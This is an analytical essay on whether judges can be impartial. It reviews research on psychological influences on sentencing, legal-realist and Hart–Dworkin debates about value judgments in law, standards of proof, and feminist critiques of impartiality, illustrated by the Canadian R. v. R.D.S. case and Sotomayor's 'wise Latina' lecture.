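An earlier sentence can also push a judge's later ones away from it. In Pennsylvania, judges gave 25% shorter sentences for less serious crimes if they had sentenced someone for a very serious crime in the previous nine months, presumably because the lesser crimes seemed milder by comparison. Yet in an experiment, the sentence in the previous case acted as an anchor and pulled the next one towards it. Researchers cannot yet predict which effect a previous case will have on a particular judge.

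### Excluded evidence and sympathy

Judges sometimes have to hear evidence to decide whether it is admissible, and then disregard it if it isn't. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested whether trial judges in Arizona could do this, using an invented sexual assault case. Among judges who read only the admissible evidence, 49% convicted the defendant. The others also read a remark about the complainant's sexual history, which Arizona law excludes. Most of them ruled it inadmissible, but only 20% of this second group convicted.

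Judges also had trouble ignoring confidential lawyer-client conversations and a party's past convictions. But when they decided whether the police had enough evidence to justify a search, knowing that the search had found something incriminating did not change their answers. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges relied on precedents here instead of estimating probabilities, so clear legal rules may offer some protection.

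Sympathy can influence how judges read a statute as well as how they assess facts. In another experiment, judges interpreted a medical marijuana law more favourably for a man dying of bone cancer than for a 19-year-old who had seizures. Judges also favoured the more sympathetic party in a simulated war-crimes appeal. Compassion is sometimes legally relevant, as in sentencing, but the meaning of the marijuana law should not have depended on which patient was in court.

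### Football, weather and mood

Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan tested whether mood affects sentencing in Louisiana's juvenile courts by comparing sentences in the week after games played by Louisiana State University's popular football team. After the team unexpectedly lost, judges gave longer sentences to Black juveniles. Sentences did not rise when the team won or when people had expected it to lose.

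Disappointment could plausibly make judges harsher, but Rachlinski and Wistrich advise caution. Many of the sentences were suspended, and the analysis did not account for this. The effect was also as strong at the end of the week as just after the game, although disappointment should fade. And because one team suffers few surprising defeats, the thousands of cases may come from a much smaller number of weeks, so anything else unusual about those weeks could affect the comparison.

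Other researchers have reported that judges are harsher on hot days or when they have slept badly. The legal scholar Holger Spamann disputed the finding about heat in a 2020 comment, *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)*. Chatziathanasiou considers research on sleep, sport and weather much less robust than research on judges' ideology, and thinks that some of it is done mainly to get sensational results. Studies that find such effects may also be more likely to be published than studies that find none, as seems to have happened with research on in-group bias.

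### Which influences have the best evidence

Of these influences, anchoring has the strongest support. Several experiments with judges found the effect with different kinds of numbers as anchors, and research on mistaken recommendations suggests that it affects real sentences too. The usual size of the effect in court is less certain, because lawyers on both sides propose figures and judges can compare a case with others they have decided.

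In studies of excluded information and sympathy, researchers controlled exactly what each judge read, so differences between the groups are hard to attribute to differences between the cases. But most of this evidence comes from hypothetical cases, and judges may try less hard to set their reactions aside in those than in real ones.

The Ramadan study ranks third. It has a large sample of real decisions and a useful comparison with non-Muslim judges, but it still needs independent replication, and it is better evidence for an effect of religious observance than of hunger.

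The evidence for fatigue is weaker than the evidence for anchoring, because results differ between courts and the best-controlled comparison found no benefit from a meal. Favourable rulings may plausibly decline by a few percentage points during some sessions, but hunger is not a plausible explanation for a fall from 65% to nearly zero. The evidence on football and weather is the weakest and gives courts little reason to change their procedures.

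## Why applying the law requires value judgments

A judge might ignore anchors, moods and the parties' backgrounds and still have to rely on values, meaning views about what is better or worse. Many legal theorists think that every judge does. Their argument has four steps:

1. A judge must choose one outcome in every case she decides.
2. The law and the evidence do not fully determine which outcome she should choose.
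3. To fill the gap, she needs a view about which outcomes, or which mistakes, are better or worse.
4. So every decision depends partly on values that the judge brings to it.

Some writers argue that judges must make value judgments because legal texts allow more than one answer, and others because evidence never gives certainty. Sociologists add that upbringing and training shape what a judge finds obvious, so she may not notice that she is making a choice.

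### Reasons that come after the result

Formalists picture a judge's decision as a short deduction. For example, if nobody may drive a car in the park and Smith drove one there, Smith must pay the fine. They have good reasons for wanting judges to work this way, because it lets people find out in advance what they may do and stops unelected judges from imposing policies that voters never chose.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected this picture in *The Path of the Law* (1897), arguing that a legal system cannot "be worked out like mathematics". He thought the deductive form proved little because "you can give any conclusion a logical form". Suppose a promoter hires a concert hall, the hall burns down before the concert, and the contract doesn't mention fire. A judge can excuse the owner by reading in an unstated condition that the hall must still exist. The result follows logically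 once she adds the condition, but she needs a reason other than logic to add it. Holmes thought judges add such conditions because of a belief about what the community does or an opinion about policy, often without realising it.

Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, went further in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), arguing that judges often start with the result they want and work back to a rule. One of his examples concerned drunk drivers. Courts in some American states, including Georgia, held that extreme recklessness could count as assault with intent to kill, while courts in others, including Iowa, required an actual intention to kill. The penalty for reckless driving was low in Georgia and high in Iowa, so by reading "intent" differently, the courts could give drunk drivers much the same punishment.

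Frank also quoted Judge Joseph Hutcheson, who said he waited for a hunch and then looked for law to justify it. Frank concluded that whatever produces the hunch makes the law. The source might be a political opinion or a witness's cough that stirs a painful memory.

The drunk-driving cases support only part of this theory. They suggest that judges considered the punishment before they decided what the offence meant. But judges in Georgia and Iowa apparently agreed about what drunk drivers deserved, which is hard to explain if each was following his own temperament. A year later, Frank (1931) acknowledged in *Are Judges Human* that rules are one of many influences on a decision, and sometimes a powerful one.

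### Llewellyn's opposed canons

Karl Llewellyn, another leading realist, found the gap in lawyers' own methods. Lawyers interpret statutes with the help of maxims called canons. Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, listed 28 canons, each with an opposing one that courts also accepted. These are four of the pairs:

| Canon | Opposing canon |
|---|---|
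| A statute cannot go beyond its text. | A court may go beyond the text to achieve the statute's purpose. |
| Every word must have an effect. | A court may disregard words that entered by mistake or contradict the rest. |
| Mentioning one thing excludes others. | A statute may mention some things only as examples. |
| Courts must follow plain language. | They need not do so if the result would be absurd or defeat the statute's purpose. |

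Suppose a park rule bans "cars, motorcycles and buses", and the police fine a woman for riding an electric scooter. Her lawyer argues that the list leaves scooters out, so they are allowed. The prosecutor replies that the list only gives examples of motor vehicles. Both rely on recognised canons of interpretation, and neither canon includes a rule for choosing between them. Llewellyn thought a lawyer had to win such an argument by showing that his reading made good sense of the situation.

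Llewellyn found the same freedom in the use of precedents. A court can apply an old rule to a new situation because the rule is well settled, or refuse because no court has ever taken the rule that far. On a single day, he counted 26 ways one state court handled its earlier decisions, all of which he considered correct.

Many of the pairs don't conflict, because one canon is an exception to the other. A rule that courts follow plain words unless the result is absurd is no more contradictory than a speed limit that exempts ambulances. But a judge still has to decide what counts as absurd. She also has to decide whether the park rule's list was meant to be complete, because the canons about lists don't settle that.

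Llewellyn thought judges' freedom was limited. In about six appeals out of ten, he wrote, the court sees the sense of the case so clearly that arranging the authorities is almost automatic. He also thought a technique was legitimate only if the court honestly used it to reach a sensible result. But judges differ about what is sensible. He contrasted judges who see law as a tool for improving society with those who value order and fear careless innovation.

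### Hart's settled core

The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the realists had noticed something important but exaggerated it. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, somebody has to decide whether the rule applies, and deduction cannot settle the question because, in Hart's words, "logic is silent on how to classify particulars".

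Legislators could not solve the problem by writing longer rules. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart gives two reasons: legislators cannot foresee every situation, and so they have not fully decided what they want. Legislators who ban cars from a park have chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers. If they never thought of a child with an electric toy car, they have not chosen between quiet and the child's pleasure, so a judge must. Hart thought this was better than fixing the answer in advance, when nobody knew what was at stake. Bix (1991) therefore reads him as making a policy argument for judicial discretion, more than a claim about language.

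A literal reading can rest on a value too. In 1931 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines applied to an aeroplane. Holmes, by then a justice, wrote for the Court that it did not, because criminal laws should give fair warning in words ordinary people understand. Hart observed that giving a criminal statute its most obvious meaning for the sake of fairness is itself a social policy.

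Hart used "value" in a broad sense that includes bad values. Under the Nazis, a judge might have chosen a sentence by asking what would terrorise the public most effectively. The decision would have been purposeful rather than mechanical, but the purpose would have been evil. So although judges need aims to decide doubtful cases, it does not follow that they must reason morally.

Hart argued against Frank that deciding by hunch does not show that a judge is ignoring the rules. A good chess player often moves without thinking about the rules, but she would cite them if someone challenged the move. A judge may likewise see the answer at once because she knows the law well. A court's power to make the final decision also does not mean that the law is whatever the court wants it to be, just as a scorer whose ruling is final can still get the score wrong.

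The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued against the idea of a settled core. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how he asked what should happen if a group of patriots wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but this one would not threaten quiet or safety. Fuller used the example to argue that the words of a rule can never settle a case on their own.

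The truck example shows that a judge may have to consider a rule's purpose even when its words are clear. But the case is difficult only because the rule's words and purpose conflict. When a commuter drives through the park to save time, both support a fine, and judges with very different politics would all impose one.

### Dworkin's right answers

Hart thought that a judge who decides a doubtful case makes new law within limits. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He thought that even in a hard case, one party usually has the stronger legal claim and is entitled to win. In his view, the judge has a duty to find out which party that is even when lawyers disagree, as an essay in The New York Review of Books explains.

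In *Natural Law Revisited*, Dworkin (1982) explains how a judge could find the answer by comparing her to someone writing one chapter of a novel that other people have begun. If the novel is *A Christmas Carol*, the next writer has to decide whether Scrooge is naturally wicked or has been corrupted by society. If only one reading fits the earlier chapters, she must use it, but if both fit, she should choose the one that makes the better novel.

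Judges do something similar with past decisions. Suppose a careless driver injures a child, and the mother, who saw the accident, claims compensation for the shock. The judge looks for principles that would explain earlier awards for accidents. She rejects those that fit the decisions too poorly, and from the rest she chooses the one that best justifies those decisions morally. Dworkin admitted that no real judge could justify the entire law this way, so he invented Hercules, a judge with superhuman powers who could.

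The test of fit can force a judge to rule against her own political views. She may believe in consumers' rights, but if courts have consistently ruled for the makers of defective products, she cannot honestly claim that those decisions rest on a principle of consumer protection. The law can also require judges to make value judgments while limiting which ones they may make. Another essay in The New York Review of Books gives the example of custody cases, where a judge must decide what is in "the best interests of the child". An earlier court may have ruled that she cannot assume a mother's care is always best, even if she believes it is.

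Dworkin therefore accepts that judges need values in hard cases, but he disagrees with Hart about whether they are discovering the law or adding to it. This disagreement matters less to a litigant than one might expect. In Dworkin's own example, one judge thinks pedestrians should look out for themselves on roads where drivers usually speed, and another thinks they are entitled to expect drivers to obey the limit. Both can interpret the precedents carefully and still disagree about an injured pedestrian's rights. Dworkin could say that one of them is mistaken, but he offers no test that both would accept.

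### Kennedy's working judge

Duncan Kennedy, a founder of critical legal studies, took the argument furthest. The movement's scholars, mostly left-wing Americans, argued from the 1970s onwards that legal reasoning conceals political choices. In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication* (1986), Kennedy imagines himself as a judge in a labour dispute. Striking bus drivers have been lying down in the road to stop buses driven by their replacements, and the company asks for a court order against them. The judge sympathises with the strikers, but the law seems to favour the company.

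Kennedy's judge keeps looking for ways to narrow the precedents, describe the facts differently or bring in a neglected principle. This can open a case that looked settled, but when it fails, he experiences the law as a real constraint. Kennedy claimed only that judges can't know beforehand whether they will get the result they want, not that they always can.

This is a serious challenge to Hart, because it means what counts as the core of a rule depends partly on how hard anyone has tried to argue around it. A judge who would have spent all weekend looking for an argument for the company may stop after an hour when the strikers need one. In *A Critique of Adjudication* (1997), Kennedy argued that ideology guides much of this work and that judges deny it, often to themselves as well as to others.

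In 1987, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum replied to the movement's broader claims by distinguishing indeterminate law, which would let a judge justify any result, from underdetermined law, which rules out many results but leaves her a choice among the rest. Kennedy's example supports only underdetermination, since his judge may fail. For instance, a judge is unlikely to find a respectable argument that the commuter's car is not a vehicle, however hard she works.

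### The cost of mistakes

Even if a law is clear, the facts may not be. Frank quoted Justice Miller of the US Supreme Court, who was surprised at how readily his colleagues agreed about law and how often they disagreed about facts. A judge who is unsure whether a defendant is guilty must decide how sure she needs to be.

Let *p* be the probability of guilt. Let *C* be the cost of convicting an innocent person, compared with acquitting him, and *A* the cost of acquitting a guilty one, compared with convicting him. The expected cost of a conviction is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the defendant is innocent with probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of an acquittal is *p* × *A*. Conviction is the less costly choice when (1 − *p*)*C* is smaller than *pA*, or

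*p* > *C*/(*C* + *A*)

William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that *C* is ten times *A*, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one. The threshold rises with the ratio:

| Cost of a wrongful conviction, relative to a wrongful acquittal | Probability of guilt required |
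|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 10 times (Blackstone) | 91% |
| 100 times (Franklin) | 99% |

Two judges might both think that a defendant is 95% likely to be guilty. The one who agrees with Blackstone should convict, and the one who agrees with Franklin should acquit. Studying the same evidence more carefully wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Blackstone may instead have meant how many mistakes of each kind the courts should make, and those numbers would also depend on how many innocent people stand trial.

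The law makes part of this choice for the judge by setting a standard of proof. In most civil cases, a claim only has to be more likely true than not, which treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt but rarely put a number on it. In 1978 the federal judge Jack Weinstein surveyed the judges of his New York court, and those who gave a figure put it anywhere from 76% to 95%. By this formula, the lowest figure implies that a wrongful conviction is about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the highest implies that it is 19 times as bad. The judges were interpreting a legal phrase and may not have thought about ratios, but their answers would lead to different verdicts in some cases.

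In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people rightly want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

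Heather Douglas extended this argument in 2000 to decisions that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. Pathologists who examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting every borderline slide as a tumour would raise the risk of a false alarm, while counting none would raise the risk of missing a real danger. A trial judge faces a similar choice about a doubtful witness long before the verdict.

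Douglas also argues that values may affect how much evidence someone requires but may not replace evidence. A judge may demand strong proof because prison is a terrible punishment, but she may not treat the harshness of prison as evidence that the defendant was somewhere else.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. The same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so a scientist who doesn't know its use has no single threshold to apply. Rudner had anticipated this answer and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey thought that being 90% confident did not require accepting any further hypothesis. He seems right, but his proposal does not remove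 the choices Douglas described, because the reported probability depends on how someone classified the slides.

An expert witness can often follow Jeffrey's advice. A DNA analyst, for example, can report how strongly a sample points to the defendant and leave the verdict to the court. The judge can't pass on the decision in the same way. She must convict or acquit, and she can't reduce the sentence to reflect her doubt about the defendant's guilt. If Parliament set the threshold for conviction at a 91% probability of guilt, she would no longer have to weigh wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals, but she would still have to estimate the probability.

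### Where judges' values come from

Holmes suspected that fear of socialism among the comfortable classes had unconsciously influenced judges in Britain and America. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu developed a general theory of such influences in *The Force of Law*, published in French in 1986. He described law as a field, a social arena in which judges, lawyers and scholars compete for the authority to say what the law means. They bring what he called a habitus, lasting dispositions acquired from family, school and training that make some conclusions feel natural.

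Bourdieu regarded law as more than a tool of the ruling class, because judges are limited by having to justify their conclusions from legal texts in ways that other lawyers will accept. But judges also tend to share a background and education with people who hold political and economic power, so they find similar things reasonable. Legal language then hides their value judgments. A judge who writes that a tenant "failed to act as a reasonable person would" seems to report a fact, although somebody had to decide what was reasonable.

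Critics often argue that habitus leaves people too little room to change their minds or resist their upbringing. Richard Jenkins made this criticism of Bourdieu's wider work in 1982. *The Force of Law* is also hard to test, because it is mainly theoretical and doesn't predict which cases judges from other backgrounds would decide differently.

The British legal scholar J. A. G. Griffith argued in *The Politics of the Judiciary* (1977) that senior judges in England had similar backgrounds, which gave them similar ideas of the public interest. About four in five had attended fee-paying schools and then Oxford or Cambridge, and most had spent their careers as barristers. Griffith thought their ideas of the public interest favoured the state, law and order, property rights and broadly conservative politics, and he supported this with cases about trade unions, police powers, protest and other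 politically sensitive subjects. He did not accuse the judges of conscious bias or of lying about their reasons.

Simon Lee objected in *Judging Judges* (1988) that English judges often disagreed despite their similar backgrounds. In 1985 Victoria Gillick lost a case about whether doctors could give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. Five of the nine judges who heard the case across three courts sided with her, but she lost three to two in the House of Lords. Later decisions also fit poorly with Griffith's picture of judges who protect the state. In 2004, eight of nine Law Lords ruled against the government's indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, after Parliament had given the courts a new Human Rights Act to apply.

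These cases show that a shared background does not dictate results, but it could still influence them. Judges who disagree about contraception might all give too little weight to the interests of trade unions. A better test would compare judges from different backgrounds on similar cases, as the asylum figures begin to do for judges who once represented immigrants and judges who once worked in enforcement. Frank thought that writers who stressed judges' economic and social background had oversimplified, because a judge's personal experiences often cut across the prejudices of his class.

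### How often values change the result

Judges always rely on values in a weak sense, because even a judge who applies a clear rule to a clear case acts on the view that judges ought to follow the law. But nearly all judges share that view, so it rarely explains why they rule differently.

A judge's values can change the result when the words of a law, its purpose and the precedents conflict or leave a question open. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo counted his own standards of justice among the things that went into a decision. But he thought that most cases in his court, the highest in New York, could reasonably be decided in only one way. This is close to Llewellyn's estimate that six appeals in ten were almost automatic. Both estimates are impressions, and they concern appeals, where doubtful questions of law are probably more common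 than in ordinary trials.

How judges weigh mistakes is relevant whenever the facts are in dispute, even when everyone agrees about the law. It changes the verdict only if the probability of guilt falls between the thresholds that different judges would use. The New York judges who gave figures between 76% and 95% would all acquit a defendant who was 60% likely to be guilty, and all convict one who was 99% likely to be. They would disagree about a defendant who was 85% likely to be guilty.

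Bourdieu's and Griffith's theories aren't limited to a particular group of cases. If they are right, a judge's background could influence even decisions that every judge considers easy, and agreement among judges would not be evidence against that influence. But neither measured how often background changes the result. Their work gives good reason to look for shared values among judges, but much weaker evidence that those values usually decide who wins.

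## Whether a judge with values can still be impartial

A judge who has values can still be impartial in the sense of treating the parties equally, which is roughly the root sense in *White*, because the judge can apply the same values to both sides. Many people conclude that judges cannot be impartial because they have values. They are right if being impartial means having no standpoint, since values are part of a standpoint.

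Suppose a judge believes that people should keep their promises even when the bargain turns out badly. A widow has agreed to pay a builder twice the usual price for a new roof. Precedent doesn't settle whether she must pay, and the judge rules that she must. A week later, the judge orders another builder to finish a different widow's roof at half the usual price, because he had agreed to. A more forgiving judge might have decided both cases the other way, so the judge's values mattered. But neither the first widow nor the second builder lost because of who they were. If the widow and the builder in either case had swapped roles, the winner would have changed too. A judge who simply preferred widows would fail this test, because she would rule for the widow in both cases.

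A judge can pass this test and still mostly favour one kind of party, as the judge who distrusts alibis does. The losing side may therefore feel that the judge's standpoint suits someone else.

### Detachment as something to approach

Some writers think a judge should set aside as much of her own standpoint as she can, even if she can't set aside all of it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave this idea its best-known form in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that a view is more objective the less it depends on a person's particular makeup and position in the world. People reach a more objective view by stepping back and treating their earlier view as one more thing to explain.

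For example, a judge who doubts a tenant's story might remember that she is a landlord herself. She can ask whether someone who had never let a flat would find the story odd, and then whether someone of a different age, schooling or income would. The Australian Law Reform Commission cites Nagel against the idea that judges can put all their preconceptions aside, and he did deny that anyone could escape their own standpoint completely. Some judges can still be more impartial than others, even if none is perfectly impartial.

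Judges who favour detachment know that it is difficult. Gerard Brennan, a former Chief Justice of Australia, wrote that a judge must recognise her prejudices and consciously disregard them, which he called "easy to say: not always easy to achieve". The Arizona judges showed this difficulty when they ruled a remark inadmissible and then let it influence their verdicts.

A more serious objection is that a fully detached judge would lack knowledge she needs. In *Redressing the Imbalances*, Devlin and Pothier (1999–2000) imagine a judge who comes from Mars and knows nothing of race, gender, age, history or culture. She could not choose between two witnesses who contradict each other, because she would have no idea how people usually behave. A judge therefore has to keep some of her beliefs about the world. Nagel's method helps her check a belief she already doubts, but it doesn't tell her which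 beliefs she may keep.

### A duty owed to the parties

In *The Possibility of Impartiality* (2005), William Lucy argues that the ordinary meaning of impartiality depends more on the context in which people use the word than on any theory of justice. In court, it includes being open to each party's legal claims and not prejudging them. A judge can do both while holding all sorts of opinions.

Joe McIntyre, an Australian legal scholar, argues that an influence threatens impartiality if it could affect the decision, would make the judge depart from the proper way of deciding, and has no justification in the judge's role. Dislike of a defendant's accent clearly meets all three conditions. A harder example is a judge who hears injury claims every week and comes to distrust certain medical experts. In 1989 the High Court of Australia accepted that such a judge may find it almost impossible to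 forget her opinion of an expert, but held that this alone does not disqualify her.

McIntyre's test depends on the word "proper", and people who disagree about impartiality usually disagree about what is proper. Beverley McLachlin, later Chief Justice of Canada, tried to be more specific by separating preconceptions that conflict with the law, such as racial prejudice, from those the legal system has adopted, such as equality and the presumption of innocence. This distinction deals with the clearest cases, but many of a judge's beliefs fall into neither group, such as beliefs about how often police officers lie.

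### The standpoint that nobody notices

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought the ideal of impartiality itself did harm. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that people who try to be impartial set aside the details of a situation, their own feelings and the differences between people, hoping to reach one view that everyone could share. She thought this was impossible, and that they usually end up with the view of the groups whose experience already counts as normal. That view then looks neutral, and everyone else seems to be asking for special treatment. She also thought that belief in impartial officials makes it easier to leave ordinary people out of decisions.

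The law of self-defence gives her some support. In 1986 a Canadian woman, Lyn Lavallee, shot her violent partner in the back of the head as he left the room after threatening her. If a judge pictures self-defence as a fight between two men of similar strength, Lavallee's fear looks unreasonable because her partner was walking away. The Supreme Court of Canada restored her acquittal in 1990 and accepted a psychiatrist's evidence about how battered women learn to predict violence. Justice Bertha Wilson observed that it was hard to imagine what an ordinary man would do in Lavallee's position because men are rarely in it.

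The legal scholar Reg Graycar similarly argues that nobody sees a judge's being white or male as an obstacle to impartiality, because people do not recognise either as a position. In 1978 Australia's Chief Justice, Garfield Barwick, openly relied on his own experience to say that buyers and sellers of land do not usually sign the contract at the same time. The Australian Law Reform Commission uses this case to question whether it is novel for a judge to draw on personal experience. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a remark about signing contracts does not suggest that a witness is prejudiced.

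Young's critics can reply that she relies on the ideal she attacks. If courts treat one group's experience as normal without good reason, they are partial to that group, and the remedy is to be more impartial. This fits Lavallee's case, where the court kept the requirement of a reasonable belief but corrected its view of who might hold one.

Young could accept that courts owe everyone equal respect and still reject the idea of a detached judge who sees what is best for all. She preferred that people in different positions reach decisions by talking to one another. This is an attractive way to make laws, but it is less helpful in a trial, where the parties have already failed to agree and somebody else has to decide.

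### Judging from several perspectives

Other feminist scholars wanted to improve the ideal of impartiality. In 1988, Judith Resnik questioned why lawyers expected judges to keep their distance from people they have so much power over. Martha Minow wrote in 1992 that judges and jurors should use what they know but suspend their conclusions "long enough to be surprised". She thought judges who pretend not to know things leave their own assumptions unexamined.

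Jennifer Nedelsky took a related idea from the philosopher Hannah Arendt's interpretation of Immanuel Kant. Kant thought people could escape their private quirks through an "enlargement of mind", which means considering a question from other people's positions. Nedelsky argues that the more of these perspectives a judge considers, the less likely she is to be trapped in one.

Nagel's judge tries to remove whatever is peculiar to her. Nedelsky's judge tries to take in what other people see, so in the tenant's case she would ask what a tenant, a neighbour and another landlord might each notice. The two methods will often lead to the same correction, but Nedelsky's has an advantage when people in a certain position know something that others don't, as Lavallee knew what her partner's threats meant.

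Young herself doubted that anyone could adopt another person's position. In *Intersecting Voices* (1997), she warned that people who try often project their own fears and hopes onto the other person, and she recommended asking questions and listening. The perspectives may also conflict. A judge who fully understands both the tenant and the landlord still has to decide between them, and she can't learn how much weight each view deserves by understanding a third person. A judge who uses Nedelsky's method is better informed, but she needs the law and her own values to reach a decision.

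### A remark about the police

The Canadian case about Judge Sparks's remarks on the police, *R. v. S. (R.D.)*, tested these ideas in court. In October 1993 a white police officer in Halifax, Nova Scotia, was arresting a Black teenager on suspicion of car theft when the boy's 15-year-old cousin, known as R.D.S., rode up on a bicycle. According to the officer, R.D.S. deliberately rode into his leg, yelled at him and pushed him. R.D.S. denied touching him. He said he had only talked to his cousin, and that the officer had told him to shut up or he would be arrested too. The officer put both boys in neck holds. He and R.D.S. were the only witnesses at the trial.

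Judge Sparks found that the prosecution had not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. She then responded to its argument that there was no reason to disbelieve the officer. She said she was not accusing the officer of misleading the court or overreacting, but that "certainly police officers do overreact, particularly when they're dealing with non-white groups". She added that this officer probably had overreacted, and that telling R.D.S. to shut up seemed in keeping with "the prevalent attitude of the day".

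The prosecution appealed, and Chief Justice Glube of the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia ordered a new trial because she found no evidence for these remarks. The province's higher court agreed with her by two to one in the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal's *R. v. R.D.S* (1995). The dissenting judge, Freeman, thought that Sparks had tied her comment to R.D.S.'s testimony. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. R.D.S* (1997), six judges voted to restore the acquittal and three to hold a new trial, but the six did not agree about the remarks:

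| Judges | View of the remarks | May a judge use general knowledge about race and policing to assess a witness? |
|---|---|---|
| L'Heureux-Dubé and McLachlin, with Gonthier and La Forest agreeing | Entirely appropriate | Yes, as background for weighing the evidence |
| Cory and Iacobucci | "Very close to the line" but not over it | She should avoid it unless evidence links it to the witness |
| Major, Lamer and Sopinka (dissenting) | Gave reasonable grounds to fear bias | No, not without evidence about this officer |

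Only four of the nine judges therefore approved of what Sparks had said. The votes on the law are harder to count. Cory wrote that his principles and Major's were incompatible with those of L'Heureux-Dubé and McLachlin, but Gonthier, writing one paragraph for himself and La Forest, agreed with both accounts of the law.

Major argued that Sparks had stereotyped the police. He thought the issue was whether there was evidence that racism had motivated this officer. "Whether racism exists in our society is not the issue," he wrote. He pointed out that the law had stopped treating children, prostitutes and victims of sexual assault as naturally unreliable witnesses, and thought police officers deserved to be judged as individuals too.

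Devlin and Pothier call this a false symmetry, because those other groups had long been powerless. Both writers worked on R.D.S.'s appeal, and Pothier argued part of it in court, so they are not neutral observers. Their answer seems incomplete, because an individual officer can reasonably ask for evidence about himself, no matter how powerful the police are.

They argue more convincingly that judges can use general beliefs to weigh particular testimony. If a man is accused of killing someone who attacked his child, the jury may consider that people sometimes take revenge, without assuming that every angry parent is a murderer. Sparks did the same. The prosecution had in effect also relied on a general belief, that a police officer has no reason to misreport an arrest, and Sparks only needed a reasonable doubt about that to acquit R.D.S. It would have been much more troubling if she had convicted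 someone because of a general belief about Black teenagers.

L'Heureux-Dubé and McLachlin, quoting Nedelsky, said a judge can enlarge her understanding through expert witnesses, academic studies and her own experience of the society she lives in. Devlin agreed with the acquittal but thought the two judges were too confident, because experts disagree about social questions, one judge cannot speak for a whole community, and much of what earlier judges called common sense now looks plainly racist. He also noted that police officers might describe the background differently, since the authorities had introduced sensitivity training and changed how they recruited officers after a public inquiry into the wrongful murder conviction of Donald Marshall, a Mi'kmaw man, in Nova Scotia.

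This last point favours Cory's view. Sparks already had ordinary reasons to acquit, and she made the remarks in her judgment, when the prosecution could no longer answer them. If she had raised the question of racism during the hearing, each side could have argued about it or offered evidence. Minow's advice to stay open to surprise seems to require at least giving them that chance.

A later Australian case suggests that it also matters whether the judge's belief is true. In 2014 the Court of Appeal of New South Wales considered a judge who had doubted a woman's evidence because "no normal woman in her right mind" would knowingly have unprotected sex with a man who had HIV. Two of the three appeal judges found reasonable grounds to fear bias, and their president thought the judge's preconception was wrong. The third thought the judge had merely checked his conclusion against common experience.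 Like Sparks, the judge had applied a belief about a whole group to one witness. But his belief was about what a "normal" woman would do, so it barely allowed for a witness who acted differently.

### The "wise Latina" lecture

Sonia Sotomayor made a more general claim about a judge's background in *A Latina Judge's Voice* (2001), a lecture she gave at Berkeley while she was a federal appeals judge. She was partly answering her former colleague Miriam Cedarbaum, who believed judges should try to rise above their personal sympathies. Cedarbaum also feared that talk of women judging differently would revive the old idea that women act on intuition instead of reason, which people had once used to deny them the vote.

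Sotomayor shared Cedarbaum's aim but doubted that judges could achieve it in most cases. She was not sure she agreed with the saying, often credited to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, that a wise old man and a wise old woman will reach the same conclusion. She hoped that a wise Latina's experiences would usually help her "reach a better conclusion" than a white man who had not had them.

The rest of the lecture is more cautious. Sotomayor said that nobody speaks for all women or all people of colour, and that white men can understand other people's lives if they make the effort, as the nine who decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, had done. She promised to keep checking her assumptions. But she said that experience affects "the facts that judges choose to see", and that her background would make some difference to her judging.

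Republican senators questioned Sotomayor about the remark in July 2009, after President Obama had nominated her to the Supreme Court. Jeff Sessions said it troubled him. Jon Kyl objected more precisely that she didn't just accept that a judge's background makes a difference, but was "embracing" it, as HuffPost reported. Someone can believe that no judge fully escapes her background and still think that she should treat its influence as a danger.

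Sotomayor said she had wanted to inspire young Latino students and lawyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The judge explains the ‘wise Latina’ speech* (2009). She also called the "wise Latina" line a "rhetorical riff" and pointed to her 17 years of decisions, which she said were not based on her experiences, feelings or biases. The journalist Stuart Taylor objected in *Senatorial Speeches* that she had used the line too often for it to be a slip, and that it fitted the rest of the speeches it appeared in. He seems right about that, but a judge can consistently say that her experience affects what she notices and that she does not decide cases based on it.

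The remark sounds worse when reversed. If a white male judge hoped that his experience would usually lead him to better conclusions than a Latina's, Latina litigants would have good reason to worry. Sotomayor's defenders can point out that she immediately went on to discuss race and sex discrimination cases, where experience may help a judge recognise what happened. Research on female judges gives some support to this narrower claim. But she did not limit the remark to those cases, and a better-informed judge will not always reach a better conclusion.

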